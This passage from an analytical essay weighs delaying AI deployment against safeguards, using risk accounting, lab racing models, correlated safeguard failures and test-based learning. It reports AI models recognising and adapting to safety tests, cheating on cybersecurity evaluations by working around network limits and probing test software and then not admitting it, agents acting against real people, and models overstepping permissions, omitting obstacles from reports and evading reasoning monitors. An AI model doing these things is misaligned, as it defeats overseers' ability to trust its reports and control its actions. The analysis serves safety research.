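and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down raises t and leaves k unchanged. To take invented numbers, ten months at a hazard of 0.01 a month plus a step hazard of 0.1 gives a total of 0.2, or an 18% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the time raises that to 26%. But if researchers used the extra time to halve both hazards, the chance would fall to 14%. Delay therefore has to produce enough new protection to outweigh the extra exposure.

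*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same accounting to technology as a whole. If the danger depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so total risk falls or stays the same. If the danger comes from the steps between levels, changing when they happen doesn't change the risk, and the only way to avoid it is never to take them. Stagnation also carries risk. A world repeatedly sent back to 1924 would face the last century's nuclear standoffs each time, and one of them would presumably end in catastrophe eventually. A 2025 version of the paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

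This is a good argument against slowing everything down, but it applies less to holding back one AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that delaying some technologies while speeding up others can work better than changing the pace of all of them. Their example is supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. A developer who delays a release while safety research continues is trying something similar. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the state risk of the world before advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of creating it. If he is right, waiting before that step adds little risk and could make the step much less dangerous.

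State risk may be higher once the system exists. If a company postpones a release but keeps using the possibly misaligned system for its own research, a longer delay gives that system more chances to do harm.

### What safety research would have to achieve

Gan uses this accounting to ask when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a maximum delay. The answer depends on how much safety research achieves in a month, which nobody has measured. A short delay reduces the risk a lot if research is productive, but meeting the same ceiling could take years if research is weak.

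The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also supplied the 18-month development period and 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's study of safety spending. The numbers are the group's judgments, given "for the sake of example". The group favours a slowdown and, according to Axios' *First look*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan also cites much lower estimates, including a forecasting group's 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

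In Gan's scenario, the combined hazard from three companies may not exceed about 0.049 a month, and no capability milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the usual 5% share of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times as much, makes it only about 2.7 times as fast because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes about 17.2 months.

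The regulator has 30 months available, which is the original 18 plus the permitted 12. So the two promises are compatible only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes. More generally, the productivity a, measured relative to that assumption, must satisfy

a ≥ ln(h/c) / [m × (T + L)],

where h is the final model's unprotected state hazard, c the ceiling, m the fastest monthly growth of protection, T the full-speed development time and L the permitted delay. Below this minimum, no policy can keep both promises, whatever order the lab does the work in.

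Meeting the minimum isn't always enough, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the system. Gan proposes a learn-then-replay policy, in which the lab first spends a year on safety research alone. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the lab can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research, and every milestone arrives exactly a year late.

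| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it promise both? | Catastrophe risk at that productivity | Five-year value of services lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 57% of the assumed level | No | – | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, with a year of learning first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8% compares with 75% at full speed. The policy in the third row has a large short-term drawback, since customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Better evidence about safety research would shorten the wait if it let a regulator rule out weak research.

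The size of the improvement depends on the optimistic assumption that knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models advance, learn-then-replay requires more productive research than the scenario assumes. Gan also assumes that someone can measure the hazard. If alignment difficulty is hidden, assessors might report that a system is below the ceiling when it is far above.

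Even a well-measured ceiling gives a weak guarantee by itself. A lab that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The 8% figure is much lower because learn-then-replay keeps the hazard below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom favoured pausing once the system exists, and the AI Futures Project likewise thinks time late in development is more valuable, partly because more capable AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause devoted to safety works best at the start, cutting the chance of catastrophe to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best pause starts after about nine months. Even then, waiting helps only slightly, leaving a 27% risk compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

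Pausing very late can make things worse. At the usual rate of safety research, an extra month of pause stops helping after about month 16 of 18, because the existing model is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for research to reduce. This result is relevant to a developer with a finished system, but it assumes that the system stays in use during the pause. If the developer could switch it off, most of the risk from waiting would disappear.

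Waiting without learning adds danger, with one exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the scenario's risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later moves through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This result holds only if each step is equally risky at any speed, and many people worry that a sudden burst of progress after a pause would be especially dangerous.

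### Rivals and the value of delay

A rival can undo much of what a delay achieves. Suppose extra testing would find the fault three times out of four, but a rival may release a comparable unsafe system in the meantime, causing a loss of 400. A 20% chance of such a release raises the average loss under delay to 160, the same as with safeguards, and a two-thirds chance raises it to 300.

These figures count against delay only if the delay changes what the rival does. A rival who would release the system anyway also poses a risk if the developer deploys with safeguards, so that harm belongs in every row of the table. Delay adds to the harm only by making the rival's release more likely or more harmful.

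Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models why competing labs might not wait even when waiting is useful. A lab that slows down bears the whole cost of arriving later, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Gan calculates how much one more month must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a rule that binds all the labs, the required reduction is the monthly discount rate, r. For a lab racing against others, it is

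Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. Under a common rule it is 0.25. A month of waiting can therefore be well worth it for the industry and not for any single lab.

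In this model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch development to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would be 47%. That is far above the 8% from learn-then-replay because the labs here keep spending only 5% of their computing power on safety instead of using the extra time to redirect more to it.

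One lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that applied to all labs, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Labs may also speed up when safety improves. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, risk falls from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once racing labs speed up.

Because Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed 18-month race, the model can't independently show that competition makes labs go this fast. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that once enough firms are competing, the firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

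Delay can also slow rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's AI developers are four to eight months behind the American frontier, but expects them to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of their progress comes from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal and give American companies time to improve their security. If that is right, a national delay of a few months is less likely to let China take the lead than the gap in capabilities alone suggests. An American company that delays alone doesn't get this benefit, since its domestic competitors can carry on.

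### Limiting a system that may be misaligned

A developer who deploys with safeguards has to decide how much freedom to give a system that might be working against the developer. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study this choice without assigning a probability to misalignment. In their model, an institution such as a hospital is considering a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. It gains one point for each patient it helps, loses one for each patient it harms, and gets nothing for patients it doesn't treat. It knows the success rate in each group of patients, but an AI can use more information to decide who within a group gets the treatment.

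An aligned AI picks the patients who will benefit most, and a misaligned AI picks those who will suffer most. The hospital can protect itself by fixing the share of patients the AI may treat, or by restricting the AI's information so that it can't identify any set of patients whose success rate lies outside chosen bounds. Each combination of limits has a best-case payoff, when the AI is aligned and has the most helpful data, and a worst-case payoff, when the AI is misaligned and has the data that help it do the most harm. The hospital ranks the combinations by a weighted average of the two payoffs.

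Suppose the treatment works for four patients in nine and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI has unrestricted information and treats four ninths of the patients, it helps everyone it treats in the best case and harms everyone it treats in the worst. The payoffs are 4/9 and −4/9, and their weighted average is −1/9, which is worse than the payoff of zero from treating nobody.

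Now suppose the hospital withholds enough information that every set of patients the AI can pick out has a success rate of at least one third, and lets the AI treat one patient in six. The best case is still that every treated patient benefits, which gives a payoff of 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and two thirds suffer, which gives a payoff of −1/18. The weighted average is 1/36, so using the AI is now worthwhile.

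Fudenberg and Liang prove that limits on the treatment rate can't improve the trade-off by themselves. With unrestricted information, each point gained in the best case means a point lost in the worst. Restricting information can improve the trade-off, and in the example the best case gains three points for every point lost in the worst. Under the best restrictions, when most patients wouldn't benefit from treatment, the AI can identify those who clearly would, but not those whom treatment would clearly harm. The reverse applies when most patients would benefit.

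The hospital should rely on the AI mainly in groups where the decision is close. In the model, as the hospital puts more weight on the worst case, it stops using the AI first in the group with a success rate of 1/10 (at a weight of about 56%), then in the group at 7/10 (about 71%) and finally in the group at 4/9 (about 90%). In the close group, the hospital can withhold information from the AI until even its worst selection does little damage. In a group where treatment usually fails, even patients chosen for treatment at random would mostly suffer, so withholding information can't make the AI's worst selection safe.

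The result suggests that capping how much a deployed AI system does is a weak safeguard, because a cap cuts benefits and harms together. Moving from delay to safeguards in the example table has the same one-for-one trade-off, gaining 60 points in the easy state and losing 60 in the hidden hard state. A restriction that made harmful actions harder without making useful ones much harder would do better. If it reduced the loss in the hidden hard state from 160 to 120 and the benefit in the easy state from 80 to 75, moving from delay to safeguards would gain 55 points in the easy state and lose 20 in the hidden hard state.

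The model is less reassuring about very capable systems. It assumes that the designer knows how much the AI can infer from the information it receives, but a capable system might infer more than its designers expect. It also assumes that the AI can't get around its limits. Harm in the model grows in proportion to the number of patients treated, but loss of control might require only one successful action. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and learning about the AI over time to future work.

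### When safeguards fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But suppose a common cause disables both 5% of the time. Each safeguard then needs to fail only about 5.3% of the time for other reasons to reach the same 10% overall, and the chance that both fail is

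0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to about 5.0%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling generative AI, proves that a developer can't certify a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause of failure, however many safeguards it adds.

A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. A second safeguard that failed half the time, but independently of the first, would lower the joint failure rate to 5%, slightly below the rate with one that failed only 10% of the time but shared the common cause.

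Engineers have known for decades that programs written independently by different people can fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which this happened far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Programs written by AI have the same weakness. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues covering 224 problems and 12 models, taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

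Correlated errors matter for AI deployment because developers often use one model to monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a system of three AI agents whose joint error rate was about 3.5 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. These results come from ordinary errors, not deliberate deception, but they make it unsafe to multiply AI monitors' failure rates as if the monitors were independent.

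### Whether hidden difficulty is a common cause

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is that a system starts pretending to be aligned early in training. The paper's table marks four of the techniques as vulnerable to this, and its text adds a fifth. The vulnerable techniques include training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three are among the cheapest to use, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Sudden jumps in capability are another shared problem, and six of the seven techniques fail if a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways.

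Some combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose deception. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and doesn't depend on judging its answers. According to Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven conditions that could defeat both. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and their ratings are judgments, not measured failure rates. They also leave out monitoring and limits on what a deployed system can access.

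Those omissions matter because hidden difficulty doesn't affect every safeguard equally. Safety tests, human review and alarms for suspicious behaviour all depend on a misaligned system showing signs of misalignment, so a system that behaves well whenever someone is watching could defeat all of them. A system without access to bank accounts can't transfer money, even if every test wrongly shows that it is aligned. This makes access limits more independent of the tests than another test would be, but not completely independent. They can still fail through a software flaw or a careless employee, and a very capable system may be good at exploiting both.

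A safeguard's average failure rate can hide this problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance of hidden difficulty that always defeats two safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time overall. Both then fail together only about 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent, even though both always fail when the developer needs them most.

The example's loss of 160 is consistent with safeguards that prevent all the harm in 60% of hidden-hard cases and none in the other 40%. Adding a second set that is equally reliable and independent of the first would reduce the failure rate to 16% and the loss to 64, so even maximin would favour using safeguards. If the second set failed in exactly the same cases as the first, the loss would stay at 160. If hidden difficulty disabled every safeguard, the loss would be 400, and minimax regret as well as maximin would favour delay.

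But a delay can also fail when the difficulty is hidden, if the developer spends the time repeating tests that the system can already pass. All three options would then lose 400 in the hidden hard state. Maximin would rank them equally, and minimax regret would again select safeguards, with a largest regret of 20 compared with 80 for delay.

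## Whether evidence can reveal hidden difficulty in time

A delay is worth more if the developer may learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. Economists first worked this out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

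### The value of keeping a choice open

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reduce the argument to two periods. To take invented numbers, suppose that developing a forest at once brings 10 points in the first period. In the second period, development brings another 50 points with a probability of 80%, but loses 100 if the forest turns out to be precious. Developing at once is then worth

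10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30.

If the planner will know the forest's true value by the second period, waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, because the planner will develop only in the good case. If the planner will learn nothing by then, waiting a period and then developing is worth 20, so starting now seems better.

The difference between 40 and 20 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

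Even then, waiting isn't always right. If the first period brought 25 points instead of 10, developing at once would be worth 45 points, more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility is no reason by itself to reject an action. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A delay can be irreversible too, since patients who die waiting for a cure don't benefit when it arrives.

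### Learning over time and learning from use

Whether this argument supports slower use of AI depends on where the information comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that the information arrives as time passes. In its model, an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

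Each year without a disaster makes an eventual disaster less likely. If its probability starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, two quiet decades lower the probability to about 8% and four lower it to about 3%. A sector should switch when its immediate yearly gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L the long-run loss from being stuck. Adoption therefore starts with the least dangerous sectors and spreads as μ falls.

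Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being stuck. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The waits are this long partly because the new technology is assumed to start out no better than the old one, so waiting early on gives up almost nothing. A technology that was already much better would justify starting sooner.

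Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning".

Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. There are two periods, and the second counts 90% as much as the first. A planner who can't learn whether the technology is harmful adopts it if the probability of harm is below 25%. If a period of full use would reveal any harm, and the planner could then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, the planner expects a net loss in the first period but adopts the technology anyway to find out whether it is safe.

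If nobody can reverse the adoption, the planner usually does best with partial use at first. The best first-period share is

1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

where μ is the probability of harm, b the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. This holds when the share lies between 0 and 1 and the planner expects an overall gain. At a 20% probability of harm, the planner starts with about 69% of full use instead of all of it, and at 27% with about 45% instead of none. (The January 2024 draft prints a different formula here and a different limit for the reversible case, but neither matches its own equations for expected welfare.)

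The next table gives Gans's general results. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology even without any prospect of learning.

| Source of information | Effect on early adoption if reversible | Effect on early adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Time or laboratory work | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

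The two papers are therefore compatible. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on adoption being irreversible and on information arriving even if the technology isn't used, while Gans's case for speed depends on information that comes only from using it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn but add that it might also increase the danger.

Fisher and Hanemann had already made this distinction in 1985 and also asked how much development it takes to get the information. An oil company can drill an exploratory well without developing the whole field. If a small trial of an AI system would reveal most of what a full release would, then the need to learn from use justifies a small trial rather than a fast release.

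### Which assumptions fit a hidden fault

People can realistically learn about many of AI's effects by using it. Gans points out that laboratory work can reveal the direct effects of a technology but may miss how people change their behaviour in response. Laboratory work could not have shown how students would respond to AI that writes essays.

Hidden misalignment is different because ordinary use looks reassuring until late. In the example with a benefit of 1 and damage of 4, if a period of full use would reveal harm only 10% of the time, the limit for reversible adoption falls from 39% to about 26%, barely above the 25% that applies without learning. The chance to learn from use justifies taking the risk only if use is likely to expose the fault.

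The passage of time without visible trouble is also weak evidence against hidden difficulty. A quiet year is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned system would have caused visible trouble by then. If such a system had a 5% chance of doing so, a quiet year lowers a 10% probability of hidden difficulty to about 9.5%. This is how the weak optimism in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can build up without making anyone much safer.

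Research that looks for hidden misalignment is a more promising source of evidence. Fisher and Hanemann thought that scientific research, not development itself, usually resolves uncertainty about environmental damage. Similarly, a developer can examine a model's internal workings, or test it in situations designed to elicit misbehavior, without releasing it to the public. This makes hidden misalignment closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case than to Gans's. The important difference from Acemoglu and Lensman's case is that a company learns almost nothing by waiting unless it also does the research.

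A company may also be unable to reverse a deployment. It can switch off a system that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. Even a hosted system may be hard to withdraw once hospitals or banks rely on it, so signposts help only if they give a warning before then.

Gans also finds that, when adoption is reversible, measures that reduce the damage make learning from use less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid. A developer with good safeguards therefore has less reason to release a system quickly just to find out what goes wrong.

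### A test in the example

Suppose the developer in the example puts the probabilities at 86% for the easy state, 4% for "safeguards suffice" and 10% for hidden difficulty. Without further evidence, safeguards have the highest expected value, at 55.2. Before deciding, the developer can run a test that wrongly fails 5% of systems in the first two states and catches some share of systems in the third.

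| | Test catches 30% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of hidden difficulty after a pass | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Expected value of deploying now after a pass | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Expected value of safeguards after a pass | 61.0 | 76.3 |
| Choice after a pass | Safeguards | Deploy now |
| Probability of hidden difficulty after a fail | 40% | 67% |
| Expected value of safeguards after a fail | -16.5 | -80.3 |
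| Expected value of delay after a fail | -28.3 | -60.1 |
| Choice after a fail | Safeguards | Delay |

The weaker test is useless to someone maximising expected value, because they would choose safeguards whatever the result. The stronger test raises the decision's expected value from 55.2 to about 65.8, so it is worth waiting for if the wait loses less than about 10.6 points. At the base probabilities, where hidden difficulty is 1% likely, the same test would add only about 1.5 points.

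The detection rate matters most between these two cases. A failed test leads to delay only if the test catches more than about 45% of hidden-hard systems, and a pass justifies immediate deployment only if it catches more than about 57%. Someone who thinks detection rates of 30% and 90% are equally likely should treat the test as catching 60%, which is just enough to justify immediate deployment after a pass. If they instead gave the lower rate a 60% probability, the average would fall to 54%, and a pass would no longer justify immediate deployment.

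Running more tests helps only if the tests would catch different systems. After ten passes on independent tests that each catch 30%, the probability of hidden difficulty is about 0.5%. If the ten tests always give the same result, the probability is still 7.6%.

A developer following minimax regret would use either test. Suppose the developer deploys with safeguards after a pass and delays after a fail. In the easy state, the average regret is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 23. In the hidden hard state, it is 60 multiplied by the share of dangerous systems the test misses, or 42 for the weaker test and 6 for the stronger one. The largest regret therefore falls from 60 to 42 with the weaker test and to 23 with the stronger one.

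This plan doesn't require much trust in the test. Even if the test never caught a dangerous system, the largest regret would be 60, the same as for safeguards without a test. A developer who removes the safeguards after a pass, however, relies heavily on the detection rate. When a test's quality is unknown, it seems much safer to add caution after a bad result than to reduce it after a good one.

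### When the worst-case rule ignores data

A maximin chooser ignores both tests and chooses to delay, as it did with the test in the discussion of minimax regret. In the hidden hard state, acting on one test averages -142 and acting on the other averages -106.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that this happens in a choice between a new policy and the status quo whenever the status quo has its worst payoff in at least one state where it is still the better choice. In such a state, no plan can beat the status quo on average, however good the data are. So no plan can guarantee more than that payoff, and always keeping the status quo already guarantees it.

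The example meets this condition if delay is the status quo and safeguards are the new policy, since delay does worst in the hidden hard state and is the better option there. But the condition fails if delay does worst in a state where deployment would have helped. Suppose we add the pandemic state from the discussion of maximin, worth -200 under delay and 60 with safeguards. If the stronger test has the same 5% false-alarm rate in that state, following it averages -106 in its worst state, compared with -160 for always using safeguards and -200 for always delaying. Maximin would now recommend using the test. Maximin's indifference to evidence therefore depends on treating delay as safer than deployment in the worst case.

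Montiel Olea and colleagues mainly study data that can't settle a question however much of it there is. In one of their examples, a government has trial results for a policy from other countries. It can put a limit on how different its own country might be, but more trials abroad won't reduce that limit. A developer who uses test results to predict a system's behaviour after release has a similar problem, because repeating the tests doesn't show how much that behaviour will differ.

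When the possible difference is large enough compared with the random error in the trials, many plans minimize the largest possible regret. Under the conditions the paper studies, these plans sometimes give the policy to only part of the population. The paper recommends the plan that does so least often. Under that plan, everyone gets the policy after clearly good results, no one gets it after clearly bad results, and the share rises gradually in between. For AI, this works only where a partial release would do less harm than a full one.

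### Bostrom's safety-testing model

The choice so far has been whether to act on a single test. Bostrom adds repeated tests to his model of a pause between building a superintelligent system and deploying it. The system's initial risk of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer doesn't know which and considers them equally likely, so the average initial risk is 50%.

Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk falls by another 20% of its current value, the developer runs a test. The system's probability of failing the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. After each result, the developer updates the probabilities of the seven levels by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or keep working.

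The best policy sets the launch date according to test results, launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the average wait is short but not zero, and systems that did not start out very dangerous usually launch within a year or two. Testing always helps, in some scenarios by bringing the launch forward and in others by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small, partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

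The assumption that more dangerous systems fail more often is questionable when difficulty is hidden. Suppose instead that systems starting at the two highest levels recognise every test and always pass. The next table shows the average risk at two points, given that the system has passed every test so far.

| Safety work completed | Risk without tests | Risk after passes, Bostrom's tests | Risk after passes, if the worst systems always pass |
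|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One cut of 20% | 40.0% | 23.8% | 38.3% |
| Five cuts of 20% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 15.8% |

The safety work alone lowers the risk from 50% to about 16%. With Bostrom's tests, five passes in a row then reduce the estimated risk by about three quarters. If the worst systems always pass, the same results barely lower the estimate, because they rule out mainly the moderately dangerous systems. A developer who wrongly assumed that the tests worked like Bostrom's would think the risk was about 4% when it was nearly four times as high.

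### How far test results can be trusted

Recent evidence suggests that it is getting harder to defend the assumption that test results reflect how a model normally behaves. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Developers can make a test harder to recognise by using more realistic tools and data, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

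The UK government's AI Security Institute found a different problem when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five tried to cheat. Some looked up answers online or worked around restrictions on their network access, and others probed the software that ran the test. When researchers asked about it afterwards, fewer than half of the models' answers both described the cheating and called it wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either.

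These results are not direct evidence of hidden misalignment. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which the institute takes as a sign that training affects cheating more than capability does. That is somewhat encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. But cheating can still make a test score misleading, and the institute considers it especially dangerous in work whose results are hard to check, including AI safety research.

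The study also illustrates why nobody knows the detection rate that the example needs. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cheating and checked it against cases that people had identified by hand. It warned that its counts were lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. This kind of check measures how well a monitor finds faults that people can already recognise. To assess hidden difficulty, the developer needs to know how often the monitor misses faults that nobody has recognised, and that rate is probably higher. A test that catches 90% of known faults could easily catch less than 57% of unrecognised ones, the minimum needed to justify immediate deployment in the example.

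Waiting for better tests may not reveal hidden difficulty in time if models are changing too. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-deployment tests, several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. It also says that developers can't yet guarantee that systems will always behave as intended. The institute's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divided oversight into three parts, which are auditing before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. If all three become less reliable together, a developer can't count on monitoring to make up for a poor test.

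A delay is most likely to produce useful evidence if the developer keeps one system fixed and improves the tests. If the developer keeps training more capable versions, the tests have to improve faster than the models' ability to recognise or get around them, and no one has shown that they do.

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its most dangerous evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In Gans's model, laboratory learning takes time but has no other downside. If a system can act on the outside world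 during a test, the developer also has to weigh the test's danger when deciding how much evidence to wait for.

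## How AI companies decided on releases in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the model's planned October release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Its accounts of its own work had also become less reliable.

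On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and reporting on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also said that OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task gets difficult, but that a more persistent model may overstep its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

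The word "bar" suggests a required standard, as in robust satisficing, which would mean the model's greater persistence could not make up for its overstepping. But Jain named no decision rule. Maximizing expected value could have led to the same choice, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and probably lost little by waiting.

In the example, a visible fault like this rules out the easy state. If the developer has no adequate safeguards ready, it can only deploy now or delay. Delay is better in both remaining states (10 against -100, and -100 against -400), so every rule favours it. OpenAI's decision is therefore little evidence of what it would do in a harder case, where the tests look fine and the danger is hidden.

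### The model OpenAI released instead

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, Sol, with added safeguards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests. It acknowledges that this hampers some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

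Inaccurate reporting remained a problem after the release. In its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they are more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions.

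The bar evidently doesn't require each new model to match the last one on every measure. OpenAI may have satisficed, judging that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved enough on the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have weighed the new model's benefits against its remaining faults and decided the benefits justified them. Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't easily tell which rule OpenAI used or whether it held both models to the same standard.

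### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, for its next frontier model from November to January. Smaller research projects continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

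The next table lists the main measures, based on Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The last column is an interpretation.

| Measure | Stated reason or condition | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training postponed | At least six weeks, and longer if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January | Costs and benefits, then a required standard |
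| General release of some advanced models postponed | The models had not met Anthropic's standards | Required standard |
| Internal use of one model limited | Testing was still going on | Waiting for information |
| New models that advance capabilities kept out of research on their successors | An experimental 14-day wait | Speed limit |

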